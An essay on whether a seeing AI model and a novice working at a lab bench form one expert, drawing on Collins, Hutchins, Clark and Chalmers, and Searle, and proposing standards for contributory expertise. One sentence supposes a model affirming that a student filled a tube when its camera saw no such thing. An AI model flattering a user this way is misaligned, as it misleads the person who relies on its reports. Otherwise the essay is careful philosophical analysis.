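# Whether a seeing AI model and a novice form one distributed expert

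## The claim and the terms it uses

People have mostly learned the practical skills of biology and chemistry laboratories by working beside others who already had them. A newcomer reads the procedure, watches someone carry it out, tries it and fails, and tries again under correction. AI models that take in images or video as well as text and speech can now do some of the correcting. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes one such system, LabOS, in which a camera in the wearer's glasses follows their hands and a display flashes a warning when they reach for the wrong tube. Sociologists and philosophers have argued for half a century about what an expert experimenter knows and how others learn it. Most of their work predates systems like LabOS, but it bears directly on what such systems can and cannot do for a beginner.

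A *seeing model* is an AI model that takes in images or video of the laboratory bench as well as text and speech. A *novice* is a person without practical training in the laboratory technique at issue. The *pair* is the model and the novice working together on one task.

In a harmless example, a student who has never held a pipette wants to make a dilution series of blue food dye in six tubes, each a tenth as strong as the one before. She wears glasses with a camera in the frame. She fills the second tube correctly from the first, but then goes back to the first tube to fill the third. An AI model that sees through the camera tells her, by a voice in her ear, to draw from the second tube instead. She does, and ends with six tubes that run from dark blue to almost clear. The model has no hands, and without its correction she would have made two tubes of the same strength.

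One might claim, based on such a case, that the pair has contributory expertise that neither party has alone. Contributory expertise is, roughly, the ability to do the work of a specialist field and add to it.

### Three readings

People can mean quite different things by that sentence, and evidence that settles one version may leave the others open.

On the weak reading, the pair completes a task that the novice could not complete alone. The dye series already meets this condition. So does someone who has never baked but follows a good recipe, which shows how easy the condition is to meet. The weak reading is a claim about uplift, which is how much better a person does the same work with an AI model than without it.

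On the middle reading, the pair performs as reliably as an expert. To test this, an evaluator would want many series of tubes prepared by different novices, on bad days as well as good ones, and the same number prepared by experts, because one good series doesn't establish reliability. Le Cong, the Stanford bioengineer who co-leads the LabOS group, comes close to claiming that a pair is this reliable. He told Scientific American that in one cell-biology procedure he could not tell the results of junior scientists with a week of LabOS training from those of experts. But he was judging his own system, and the week of training may simply have taught the juniors the skill. In that case, the result is evidence about teaching rather than about the pair.

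On the strong reading, the pair is itself an expert. It would have to notice when the procedure no longer fits the situation, judge what would count as a good result, and take part in the work of the field in its own right. It would also have to be a single thing of a kind that can have expertise. Distributed cognition is relevant to this requirement because it is the view that a thinking process can be spread over several people and tools. Reliability alone would not make the pair an expert, since a pipetting robot may be steadier than anyone in a lab and the people there still don't consider it a fellow experimenter.

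The term "contributory expertise" in the claim fits the strong reading, but most of the evidence anyone can gather in an afternoon is relevant to the weak one.

### Tacit knowledge

The claim is open to dispute largely because experimenters rely on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. If experimenters could write down everything they know, a model could learn it from the text and tell the novice what to do, and only her manual skill would remain in question. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named tacit knowledge and summarized it by saying that people know more than they can tell. Jonathan Livny, a senior research scientist at the Broad Institute, made the same point to The New York Times (2026): "The really good people sometimes don't know why they're that good."

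Polanyi was interested in the individual knower, whereas Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, was interested in how knowledge spreads through groups. In 1971, Collins was writing a master's dissertation on how physicists learned to build a new laser, and he described the process as more like learning a language than collecting pieces of information. He had never heard of Polanyi. Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge, and he changed his subtitle. By his own account, he spent decades conflating three things that the term covers, before separating them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

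*Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words, but it goes unsaid because somebody is keeping it secret or does not realise that the other person needs to hear it. For example, everyone in the student's laboratory might set out tubes from right to left. They could tell her this in one sentence, but nobody has, because it has not occurred to them that anyone would do it differently.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body. Collins's example is balancing on a bicycle, which people can do without being able to describe how. A laboratory example is the feel of a pipette plunger when the thumb meets the first resistance.

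*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by taking part in that community's life. The standard example is the rules of a natural language. Collins also uses the example of a master baker. A machine can reproduce much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The dye series requires a similar judgement about how uneven the six tubes can be before a colleague would tell her to start again. That depends on what the series is for and what people in that line of work tolerate.

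Collins holds that people could in principle put relational and somatic knowledge into words or formulas. He sees no way to do this for collective knowledge with anything now understood, though he calls this an assessment and not a prophecy. Real skills usually involve all three kinds, and they feel alike to the learner because each is learned by spending time with somebody who knows.

### The TEA laser

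The underlying study, Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), concerns the Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory that Collins calls "Origin" first ran one early in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building their own, and interviewed their members at length. He later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The case suited his purpose because he could judge success simply by whether the laser worked.

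The laser equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Laboratories learned the technique through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory with a working laser, or by taking on people from one. Of the twelve links he traced, four involved somebody moving for a long period.

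Contact was often not enough either. Groups made a friendly visit to a working laboratory, built the laser, found that it failed and went back for more help. Collins found that even the successful builders did not fully understand their own machine. His favourite example, which Collins and Thorne (2026) repeat in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, is the laser's capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery. A physicist working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the lead from it to the top electrode would then be too long, with too much inductance for the laser to work. A physicist who had seen a working laser would copy its odd metal frame, which held the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, and would succeed, perhaps without thinking about inductance. Source laboratories could also treat a detail as important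 when it was not. One gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found the machining impossible, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

Collins's *Changing Order* (1985) adds that no scientist succeeded when the informant was a "middle man", a go-between rather than a builder. An AI model that has learned about laboratory work from text looks very much like a middle man.

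This study of seven laboratories is limited evidence because it concerns a single device at a time when it was new. Rivalry also played a part. Several scientists admitted to answering visitors' questions truthfully while volunteering nothing, so some of what personal contact supplied was information that people had been withholding. Collins now says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational. If so, the study shows that the written record of a new technique leaves out things that decide success, but not that those things were impossible to write down. For an old and common technique like pipetting, many people have written them down.

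The study also shows that even the best experts can get unreliable results. One physicist reported that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five, even though the people who ran them were the best in the world at it. Matching an expert's reliability is different from being an expert, and in a young field it may be rather easy.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

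Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans later built a classification of expertise on this work, and two of its categories matter most here. They define contributory expertise as enough skill and tacit knowledge to participate fully in an activity (American Scientist, 2008). The typical example is being able to perform experiments in a specialised science. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a specialist field, which a person may have without being able to do its work.

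The second idea, interactional expertise, came out of Collins's fieldwork. He spent decades among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and over lunch one day he noticed that he was holding his own in their technical conversation, with no physics beyond school. "They are never going to give me a job," he told Crease (2007), in *Experts*, but a listener would have had trouble picking out the outsider. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, state the general principle. Language and practice together make up a community's way of life, and a person immersed only in the language can come to understand the practice but not learn to do it. Their boldest version is the conjecture that no test confined to language could distinguish a perfect interactional expert from a practitioner.

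Under these definitions, interactional expertise is the highest class open to a model that handles only text. Such a model learns only from language, which can give it at most an understanding of practice. It might describe a dilution series faultlessly, but it would never have made one.

Collins has given reasons to doubt that text-only models reach the ceiling. He objects that they did not grow up among speakers, not that they lack bodies. He accepts the case of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth who grew up among speakers and, according to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, spoke with complete fluency. Collins and Thorne argue that specialists pass on their tacit knowledge largely by talking, within small groups that trust each other, and that language models have learned from what people wrote down afterwards.

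Two concessions in the same paper weaken the objection for ordinary bench work. As a technique becomes established, its users write down more of what they know, so the gap is widest at the research frontier. Collins and Thorne also call molecular biology "hypernormal" science, meaning that its members agree so thoroughly on procedures and assumptions that Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines should not contribute to its research front. This exception matters because molecular biology is one of the fields where people most want to know what a novice and a model can do together.

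The line between interactional and contributory expertise is also unclear. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, admit that they have not settled where it falls. On their account, peer reviewers are mainly interactional experts, but they clearly contribute to the science. The same difficulty arises with an AI model whose spoken warning stops the student from spoiling her third tube.

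### What a camera adds

The argument about text-only models assumed that everything reached them in words. That assumption fails for a model with a camera. The camera makes the most difference to relational tacit knowledge, which goes unstated because nobody thought to mention it. A novice who doesn't know that the order of her tubes matters cannot report that she has set them out in the wrong order, but a camera still captures the order.

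A seeing model can also pick up things that experts do not know they do. The New York Times describes a start-up, Transfyr, that films scientists with cameras on headbands and above the bench, and trains AI models on the recordings. One technician, whose colleagues credited her with "magic hands", turned out to be letting a 90-second step run for 120 seconds because she started her timer late. The extra time improved the result. She had not realised she was doing this, so she could not have put it in a protocol or mentioned it in an interview.

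Someone can see everything in a scene without knowing which details matter. Visitors to the laser builders saw working machines, with nothing hidden, and missed the crucial parts. A physicist at Origin did notice that another group's success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and he credited previous experience for his noticing it. Brian Nosek, who studies replication at the University of Virginia, makes a similar point about Transfyr, saying that any of the details might matter and nobody yet knows which do. To prove that the system improves science, he suggests, the company should take 50 laboratories, track half of the experiments, and compare their progress with that of the untracked half.

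Ribeiro's *The Role of Interactional Expertise in Interpreting* (2007) offers a suggestive human parallel. It studies three Japanese-Portuguese interpreters who had supported the transfer of technology from a Japanese steel company to a Brazilian one for more than 30 years. They worked physically close to the steel-making, and Ribeiro concludes that this made interactional expertise easier to acquire, but what they acquired was still interactional expertise. If models resemble the interpreters, a camera should improve a model's understanding of the bench without turning it into an experimenter.

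The other two kinds of tacit knowledge are bodily and collective. A camera may show an air bubble in the pipette tip, but it does not convey the resistance of the plunger, which the student feels but cannot interpret. The case for the pair is most attractive here because each has something the other lacks, though they still have to communicate it. On collective knowledge, Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, allows that models which understood speech and recognised objects well enough might one day acquire the equivalent of a child's first socialisation, which involves much more than seeing one bench for one afternoon.

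The camera weakens the old argument but does not overturn it, because the model alone still does not practise. If there is any contributory expertise here, it has to come from combining the model with the novice's hands, so the claim is about the two together.

### Who needs the answer

Laboratories that train staff need it because they lose time and money when a procedure that works for one person fails for the next. The middle reading is the one for them to test, along with what the trainee can do after taking off the glasses, which that reading leaves open.

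The other people who need it assess the risk that somebody will misuse biology. They ask whether a lack of hands-on skill still hinders a person who has the literature and bad intentions, as it once hindered physicists who had the literature. They cannot wait for philosophers to settle the strong reading, and even the weak reading matters if it holds for a task that used to stop people. But a long project has many tasks, and some fail for reasons that nobody present understands. A model and a novice who have only followed a known procedure have not shown how they would handle such a failure.

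## Whether two parties can form one cognitive system

An assessor looking for an expert at the student's bench first has to decide whether to examine the student, the model, or the two together. The main argument for examining the two together comes from studies of ships and aircraft. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) describes boarding a US Navy ship in 1980 to study what its engine-room operators knew, then becoming interested in its navigation team. He came to think that cognitive scientists had been studying too small a unit. A group can have cognitive properties that depend on how it is organised and can't be predicted from knowing its members, so he studied the navigation team as a whole.

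### How a ship's team fixes its position

One person can usually navigate a large ship in open water. When the ship enters or leaves port, the work may be too much for one person, and a team takes over. An observer points a telescopic sight at a landmark, such as a lighthouse, and reads out three digits from a scale. A colleague writes them down, and a plotter turns them back into a direction and draws a line through the lighthouse on the chart. The ship is somewhere on that line. Bearings on two other landmarks give two more lines, and the ship is where the three cross.

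In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed teams doing this work aboard several ships. They noticed that a bearing may be only a string of digits to the observer, whereas the plotter has to treat it as a direction in the world. Two bearing lines would be enough to locate the ship, but the plotter always draws a third to expose mistakes. The three lines form a small triangle, which grows if any of the bearings is wrong.

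The plotter ends up knowing where the ship is, but the reliability belongs only to the group. Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error inside the teams, yet the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. Anyone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected that there were many errors.

On their account, catching an error requires somebody to have access to the mistake or some sign of it, know what the right result would look like, pay attention, and see the task from an angle at which the mistake shows. Navigation teams meet the second condition unusually well because newcomers start with simple jobs like taking bearings and move up to plotting. The person who receives a bad bearing has therefore already done the observer's job and can guess what went wrong.

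The student and the model meet some of these conditions. The camera lets the model see her mistakes, and it detected her return to the first tube because it had predicted that a different tube would come next. The model resembles the evaluator on some ships' teams, who does none of the computing but watches the others for errors, so its lack of hands doesn't exclude it from the system. But the evaluator is a qualified navigator, whereas the model has never used a pipette. The student can also catch few of the model's mistakes, so the model does nearly all the checking.

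### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

In the navigation case, people did all the thinking and the group only made it more reliable. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes a system that does something its human members no longer do. An airliner's wing suits fast flight, so as the plane slows to land, the crew has to extend panels called slats and flaps to keep enough lift. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. Hutchins follows these speeds through the cockpit of an MD-80 jet, using an airline's operations manual and his observations from more than 100 flights.

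The minimum speed for the wing with nothing extended is one example. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, one pilot reads the plane's weight off the fuel display and finds the card for that weight in a printed booklet. For 122,000 pounds, the card lists 227 knots. The pilot puts the card where both can see it, says the figure aloud, and slides a small marker called a speed bug to 227 on the rim of the airspeed dial. The other pilot repeats the figure and sets a bug on a second dial. Neither pilot needs the number after that. When the plane slows and the needle nears the bug, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting by name, and the other moves a handle to the label with that name.

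Hutchins does not consider the bug a memory aid, because it does not improve the pilot's memory. Instead of remembering a number, the pilot judges whether a needle is near a mark. Hutchins calls the whole arrangement the cockpit's memory, since the crew creates a lasting record inside the cockpit that later guides what they do. He argues that even a complete theory of individual human memory would not explain how this works. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, describes his approach as an advance on studies of individual pilots but still an inadequate description of the cockpit.

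The dye series involves the same sort of memory. The model keeps track of which tubes are full and which comes next, so the student doesn't have to, and under Hutchins's definition the pair remembers her place. But she would get much the same benefit from numbering the caps, and under the same definition she and the numbered tubes would also be a system that remembers. Hutchins treats the cockpit as one system to explain how crews get their work done, without claiming that the system is itself a pilot.

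Joining a system does not always help. Hutchins warns that two heads are not always better than one, and his computer simulations of groups led him to conclude, to his surprise, that more communication is not always better either. A model that commented on every movement of the student's hands might well make her perform worse.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for a bolder claim in *The Extended Mind* (1998), that a person's mind can include things outside the body. Osler (2025) retells their example in *Hallucinating with AI*. Inga and Otto both want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers where it is. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so is part of his memory. On their view, Otto already believed that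 the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

Most notebooks don't qualify as part of a person's cognitive system, because the resource has to be constantly available and easy to access, and the person has to endorse what it contains without checking. Clark and Chalmers are less confident that the person must also have consciously accepted the information earlier.

The student most clearly fails the condition of constant availability. She wears the glasses for an afternoon, and the laboratory can take them back. A technician who had used the same camera and model every working day for a year would come much closer to meeting it. The condition therefore depends on how long and how regularly a person has used the model, so a demonstration with somebody who first put the glasses on that morning cannot satisfy it.

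Access is easier for the student than for Otto in one respect, because the model warns her without being asked, while Otto has to open his notebook. It is harder when her hand hides a tube from the camera or when she can't put a question into words.

The novice almost perfectly meets the condition of endorsement without checking. When the model told her to use the second tube, she did so because she had no means of checking the instruction. An experienced technician would compare the same instruction with her own sense of how a dilution series should go. By this condition, then, the model is closer to being part of the novice's mind than of the expert's, and the person who best meets the condition is the least able to notice a bad instruction.

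The two cases differ most on the uncertain fourth condition. Otto learned the address and wrote it down, whereas the student never knew what the model tells her. Dropping this condition would make it hard to explain why a person who trusts an encyclopedia doesn't already believe everything in it.

Even if the model and the student met every condition, that would not quite show that the two form one expert. Otto's notebook enlarges his mind but doesn't create a third party composed of him and the notebook. If the model were to the student what the notebook is to Otto, its knowledge would become hers, and she would be the expert while she wears the glasses. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mind might extend into another's, which is a better parallel for a competence that two parties hold jointly. Osler describes research on long-married couples who recall an event together, each adding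 details, so that the memory belongs to both and is not reducible to either. But such couples have had years to learn what the other remembers.

### Extended or consulted

Philosophers now disagree about whether language models can extend a mind as Otto's notebook does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paul Smart, Robert Clowes and Clark himself argued in 2025 for a structural convergence between the extended-mind thesis and models that fetch material from an outside store before answering. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025) makes a broader claim. It states the three main conditions, then counts all external cognitive supports, including conversations with ChatGPT, as parts of a person's baseline reasoning system.

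Margondai and colleagues disagree, concluding that a language model that is used well "is consulted, not extended." Language models tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right, so a sensible user does not accept their output automatically. Margondai and colleagues also regard automatic endorsement as the main way teams of humans and AI models fail. Such a well-used model therefore doesn't meet the classical conditions.

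This argument seems right about careful users, but it doesn't show that nobody's mind extends into a model. Clark and Chalmers's condition concerns how Otto in fact treats his notebook, not whether he is wise to treat it that way. If the notebook contained the wrong address, Otto would walk to the wrong street, and on their view he would have had a false belief all along. The same is true of a student who obeys a mistaken model without checking. A closer union therefore need not make the pair more competent, because the more completely they meet the endorsement condition, the less there is to stop the model's errors from reaching the tubes.

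A defender of extension could reply that trust need not be blind. Just as people rely on their memories but still doubt a particular recollection, the student might come to trust the model about the order of the tubes and doubt it about anything the camera can't see. Margondai and colleagues prefer a looser notion, the "AI extender" of José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which does not require automatic endorsement. It better fits a model used carefully, but makes it harder to say how an extension differs from a colleague whose advice one considers and sometimes takes.

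Osler can avoid a yes-or-no answer because she, like some other theorists, holds that cognition is distributed to varying degrees. The degree depends on factors such as how intensely information flows, how long the connection lasts, how much the user trusts it and how personalised it is. Otto's notebook scores high on most of these, while a visitor's metro map scores low. With the student's glasses, information flows fast and the student trusts it, but the connection is new and isn't personalised.

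Osler also points out that a chatbot is a tool, but that people, unlike with a notebook, can also experience it as a conversational partner that confirms what they think. If the student says she has already filled the third tube, the model may agree even if the camera didn't record her filling it, and its agreement would reassure her in a way a notebook could not.

### Being connected and being a part

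Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008) that being connected to a cognitive process does not make something part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, and the strip in turn affects the room's temperature, but the bending takes place in the strip, not in the room. Similarly, the notebook can influence Otto's thinking without being part of it. They also propose a test that the notebook fails, arguing that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink on paper has meaning only because people read it in a certain way.

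Clark replied that the notebook doesn't have to think. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it belongs to a thinking system because of what it does there. Hutchins has a further defence, because his case rested on more than a connection between the parts. He traced a speed from the fuel display to the wing and showed what happened to it at each step. An assessor can do the same at the bench. The student would have spoiled her series without the model or without the ceiling light, but of the two, only the model picked out the wrong tube and selected a correction.

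The objection takes a different form when the second party is an AI model, because many people think that a model does some thinking of its own. If it does, the pair is more like two people in conversation than a man with a notebook. Two people talking constantly affect each other's thoughts, but people don't normally conclude that the two are one thinker. So evidence that the model does its own thinking would suggest that it is a more impressive partner, without showing that the pair is a single mind.

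Robert Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) starts from the accepted point that people depend heavily on their surroundings when they think. He holds that the mind uses these aids but does not include them. His reason is partly practical. Psychologists can ask what a child has learned since last year because they study a person who persists from one situation to the next. If picking up a pencil turned the thinker into a different system, that question would have no stable subject.

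Defenders of Clark's view can reply that researchers can study both the lasting person and the temporary system that person forms with the AI. That reply seems good enough for assessors, who can choose what to test without agreeing on where the mind stops. A laboratory that wants to know what its trainees can do without the glasses should test the person alone, and someone who wants to know what a beginner could produce while wearing them should test the person and the AI together.

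### Whether the system knows anything

Even if the assessor accepts that the pair is a cognitive system, the pair might produce knowledge without having any. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina and the philosopher Ronald Giere disagreed about whether much larger systems that produce knowledge also have it.

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), Knorr Cetina compared particle physicists at CERN with molecular biologists. In the physics experiments, hundreds of people worked on one detector, and no single physicist could have produced the result or vouched for all of it. She concluded that the experiment as a whole had replaced the individual as the knower in physics, while in the molecular biology laboratories the individual scientist still had that role.

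In *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007), Giere agreed that such experiments were distributed cognitive systems but denied that they knew anything. In his view, a system of people and instruments can produce a cognitive result, such as an image from the Hubble Space Telescope, but only the people in it come to know something. Calling the system a knower raises the questions of whether it has intentions, whether it is conscious and whether it is responsible for its mistakes. Giere thought that answering them would add nothing to the explanation of how the image came about. Some Hubble images also rely on a distant cluster of galaxies that bends light like a lens, and he saw no sense in a mind that extends so far into space.

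Hutchins (2008) takes a position somewhere between them. He writes that inferences, decisions and judgements are often better understood as properties of the distributed system than of any individual in it. This goes further than Giere wanted to go, but it is a claim about how best to understand an outcome, and it doesn't commit Hutchins to the view that the system is conscious or responsible.

Knorr Cetina has a good reply to Giere: if no physicist can check the whole result and yet the result is known, something larger than a physicist must know it. Giere can answer that each physicist knows it by relying on colleagues, as people know most things. The dispute is hard to settle for an experiment with hundreds of members but easier for the dye series, because Knorr Cetina's argument depends on there being too much for one person to know. An experienced technician makes such a series alone,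 and the student can see the six shades of blue for herself, so the task does not require a knower made of two parties. The argument would be stronger for a project of many months in which the model did most of the reasoning and the novice most of the handling.

### The Chinese room, and the room reversed

The best-known argument about whether a whole can understand what its parts do not is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his later summary. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions for handling them. People outside send in more symbols, which he doesn't know are questions. He follows the book and sends out symbols that are correct answers. Searle concludes that a computer could run a perfect program for answering questions in Chinese and still understand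 nothing, since the man does exactly what the computer does.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists the systems reply among the standard responses to Searle. On this reply, Searle is asking about the wrong agent, because the man is only one component and any understanding would belong to the whole system. Searle answered by having the man memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The man is then the whole system, Searle argued, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Some critics replied that the man would then contain a second system, whose understanding he had no access to.

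The literary scholar Katherine Hayles, in the National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009), accepts that the room knows Chinese, "at least in a behavioral sense". But her definition of cognition is so broad that the basket of symbols and the slot in the door both count as cognizers. A seeing model would count too, but that wouldn't distinguish it from the slot.

In *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, a UC San Diego course note, Hutchins writes that mainstream cognitive scientists made a more general mistake by assuming that social systems have the same cognitive properties as the people in them. The man's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't prove that the room is ignorant, nor do the room's good answers show that anyone or anything inside it is fluent.

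The student's situation is the reverse of that of the man in Searle's room, who processes symbols by fixed rules and has no contact with what they are about. She handles the tubes herself and understands every word she hears. Her instructions come from a model that watches what she does and changes its advice accordingly. But she may not understand the reason for an instruction, since she could follow it perfectly without seeing why filling the third tube from the first would spoil the series.

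Searle's memorising move gives a different result here. Suppose the novice memorises everything the model told her. Tomorrow she can make the series by herself, and most people would say she has learned how. But each correction was a response to something she had just done, so if she makes a new mistake tomorrow, her memorised list won't contain the correction. Searle could stipulate that his book covered every question, whereas no list from one afternoon covers everything that can happen at a bench. Memorising the list therefore doesn't give her what the model contributed as they worked, which was corrections that depended on what she did.

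The systems reply is also harder to apply to the pair, because an examiner cannot question the pair as a whole. In Searle's story, every answer comes out through one slot. At the bench, an examiner who wants to know why each tube is a tenth as strong as the last must ask either the student or the model. If the student asks the model and repeats its answer, she is doing roughly what Searle's man did. Her explanation may then be evidence about the model alone, even though her six tubes are evidence about the pair working together.

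Most of Searle's critics hold that the man's own mental properties are irrelevant. Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, argues that they are exactly what matters. Whoever is right about the room, there is more reason to look at the person in the reversed case, because the student wanted the dye series in the first place and can put the pipette down. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that a language model is an autonomous agent, partly because it doesn't generate its own goals. But they think people who work with one can acquire a new form of agency, which they call "midtended", in which the technology comes closer to producing the person's intentions than any earlier tool did. This describes the student quite well, since she intended to make the series before she put the glasses on, but her intention to draw from the second tube came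 from the model.

### Where to draw the boundary

Under Hutchins's approach, an assessor may treat the pair as one system whenever following the information through both parties explains the result better than looking at either alone. This condition is easy to meet. *Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) applies distributed cognition to computer interfaces and identifies three interactions in writing a note: the writer's brain moves the fingers, the fingers move the pen, and the pen marks the page. If a person and a pen can form a functional system, a novice and a seeing AI model certainly can.

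The same reasoning makes it hard to limit the system to the student and the model. The dye series also depended on whoever wrote the procedure, prepared the dye and set out the tubes. If an experienced technician did all that, the system included an expert from the start, and six good tubes are weaker evidence of what the student and the model could do without her. An assessor should therefore record who and what was involved in a trial before crediting its result to the pair.

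Once the system's boundary is settled, the assessor can credit the pair with any abilities the evidence supports, such as keeping its place in a procedure or catching a transfer from the wrong tube. These are real cognitive abilities, and they may belong to neither party alone. An MD-80 cockpit has similar abilities, but it still needs two pilots. To call the pair one expert, the assessor also needs a standard for what an expert must be able to do and evidence from a wider range of tasks than a test with six tubes of food dye.

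## What a pair must do to count as a contributory expert

Collins and colleagues distinguish the people a science depends on from the people who have expertise in it. Their example is the driver who delivers a laboratory's heating fuel. The laboratory cannot work without the driver, who may be very skilled, since transporting hazardous chemicals takes training. But nobody thinks the driver is doing science. Collins and colleagues class the delivery as support because the driver and the scientists don't need to understand each other's work.

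Someone who solves a set of equations or compiles a literature review for scientists in another field is closer to the science. Collins and colleagues call this work a deliverable. The supplier can follow a set formula without knowing what the results are for. The scientists who ordered the work take responsibility for fitting it into their own, and if anyone has to learn about the other's field, they do. Collins and colleagues say the equation solver differs from the fuel driver only sociologically, in that solving equations belongs to science and the scientists could perhaps have done it themselves.

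A high-energy physicist who moves into gravitational-wave research contributes as an expert only after she learns the new field's language well enough to combine what she knows with what its members know.

Suppose a food chemist asked the student for her six tubes of blue dye. The chemist knows what the tubes are for and will decide whether they are good enough, so the student and the model have only supplied a deliverable. Making the tubes more accurately would not change that. The pair would be doing more if they had worked out that answering the chemist's question required eight tubes, and could explain why.

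### An unsettled border

Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, calls the distinction a fruitful starting point but criticizes Collins and Evans, who introduced it, for "substantial inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness". His was one of the criticisms that prompted them to re-examine both concepts.

*Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) defends Collins and Evans but traces how their definitions have changed. In 2002, an interactional expert needed only enough expertise to talk interestingly with scientists and analyse their work sociologically. By 2007, the definition required expertise in the field's language. In 2011, Collins added that every contributory expert also has interactional expertise. On that version, a pair that did flawless bench work but couldn't discuss it with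 people in the field would not qualify as a contributory expert.

Goddiksen also raises two cases where it is unclear whether someone counts as a contributory expert. In the first, someone who knows only the language of a field makes a suggestion in conversation that helps its members solve a problem. In the second, a chemist or a master's student in physics is useful in a physics laboratory but couldn't work there as a full researcher. The pair combines both cases, with the model making useful suggestions and the novice doing useful work.

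Collins and colleagues left the border unsettled for peer reviewers, and they also have trouble drawing it in literary criticism, where the practice itself consists of using language. They had promised to explain how it applies there, but they say they still can't. They find the problem philosophically irritating but don't think it has serious practical consequences. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) still describe the border as fuzzy, and accept that technical managers and sports coaches contribute to activities whose procedures they can't carry out.

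This relaxed attitude is reasonable for peer reviewers, because scientists know how to treat them however they are classified. It works less well for a seeing model, because someone who wants to call the pair an expert can count the model's spoken corrections as part of the practice, while a sceptic can count them as talk. An assessor can avoid this argument by testing what the pair gets done at the bench, without classifying the corrections.

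The assessor still has to name the field. In American Scientist, a reviewer of Collins and Evans's book objects that they count even driving in traffic as contributory expertise. If driving counts, making dye dilutions probably does too, and the claim about the pair becomes true but uninteresting. The same reviewer wonders whether technicians who calibrate instruments and lawyers who help with patents also contribute to an innovation. The answer depends on whether the field is instrument calibration, patent law or the science itself. Similarly, a pair might be expert at making dilution series without being expert in food chemistry.

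### From one good series to a discovery

The most lenient standard requires the pair to complete a written procedure once. This is easy to test, and it is the right standard when one success is enough. But a novice can succeed once by luck. Even many such successes establish only the weak reading, that the model gives novices uplift, and only if most novices fail without it.

A stricter standard requires the pair to repeat the procedure reliably. This rules out luck, and it is what people who order laboratory work usually want. If the pair succeeds as often as experts do, it meets the middle reading. Small differences in reliability add up over a long project. Suppose an expert makes a good series 97 times in 100 and the pair 94 times. If failures are independent, the chance of making ten good series in a row is 74% for the expert and 54% for the pair. But even a perfectly reliable pair may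 still be supplying a deliverable by following a set formula.

A third standard is to notice and diagnose a failure. Collins and colleagues give a good reason for requiring this when they argue that experts can't send just anyone in their place, because experts constantly respond to details of changing circumstances that other people have no access to. Noticing is easier than diagnosing. The student can see for herself that her last tube is too dark, and even a smoke alarm can detect a fire. The pair also has to say what went wrong, and the fault should be one that the written procedure doesn't mention, since otherwise the model could read out the answer.

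The fourth standard is adapting to changed materials. If the tubes are half the size the procedure assumes, the pair has to decide which instructions still apply and how much unevenness the chemist would tolerate. Adapting well is good evidence of expertise because the procedure no longer covers the case. The main difficulty is that a model's training data may include thousands of variations on a common technique, so what looks like adaptation may be recall. Experts also rely on recall, but an assessor should still choose a change that nobody is likely to have written about. A pair that can diagnose failures and adapt meets much of what the strong reading requires, within the field the assessor named.

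The strictest standard requires the pair to add something the field accepts. In one of the two versions Goddiksen proposes, a contributory expert's work must be able to lead to progress in the field. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte reject this version because philosophers and sociologists have never agreed on what scientific progress is, and because scientists in a dispute often think their opponents are harming the field, however expert those opponents are.

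Goddiksen's other version requires work good enough to entitle the person to authorship of a scientific paper. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte find this much more promising, because it matches what Duarte found among scientists who study the climates of the distant past. Technicians in that field wash sediment cores and prepare samples for the instruments, which they can do without knowing the theory. Those who interpret the data need to know the history of the Earth system and how the data were produced. Only contributions that require the language of the field lead to authorship.

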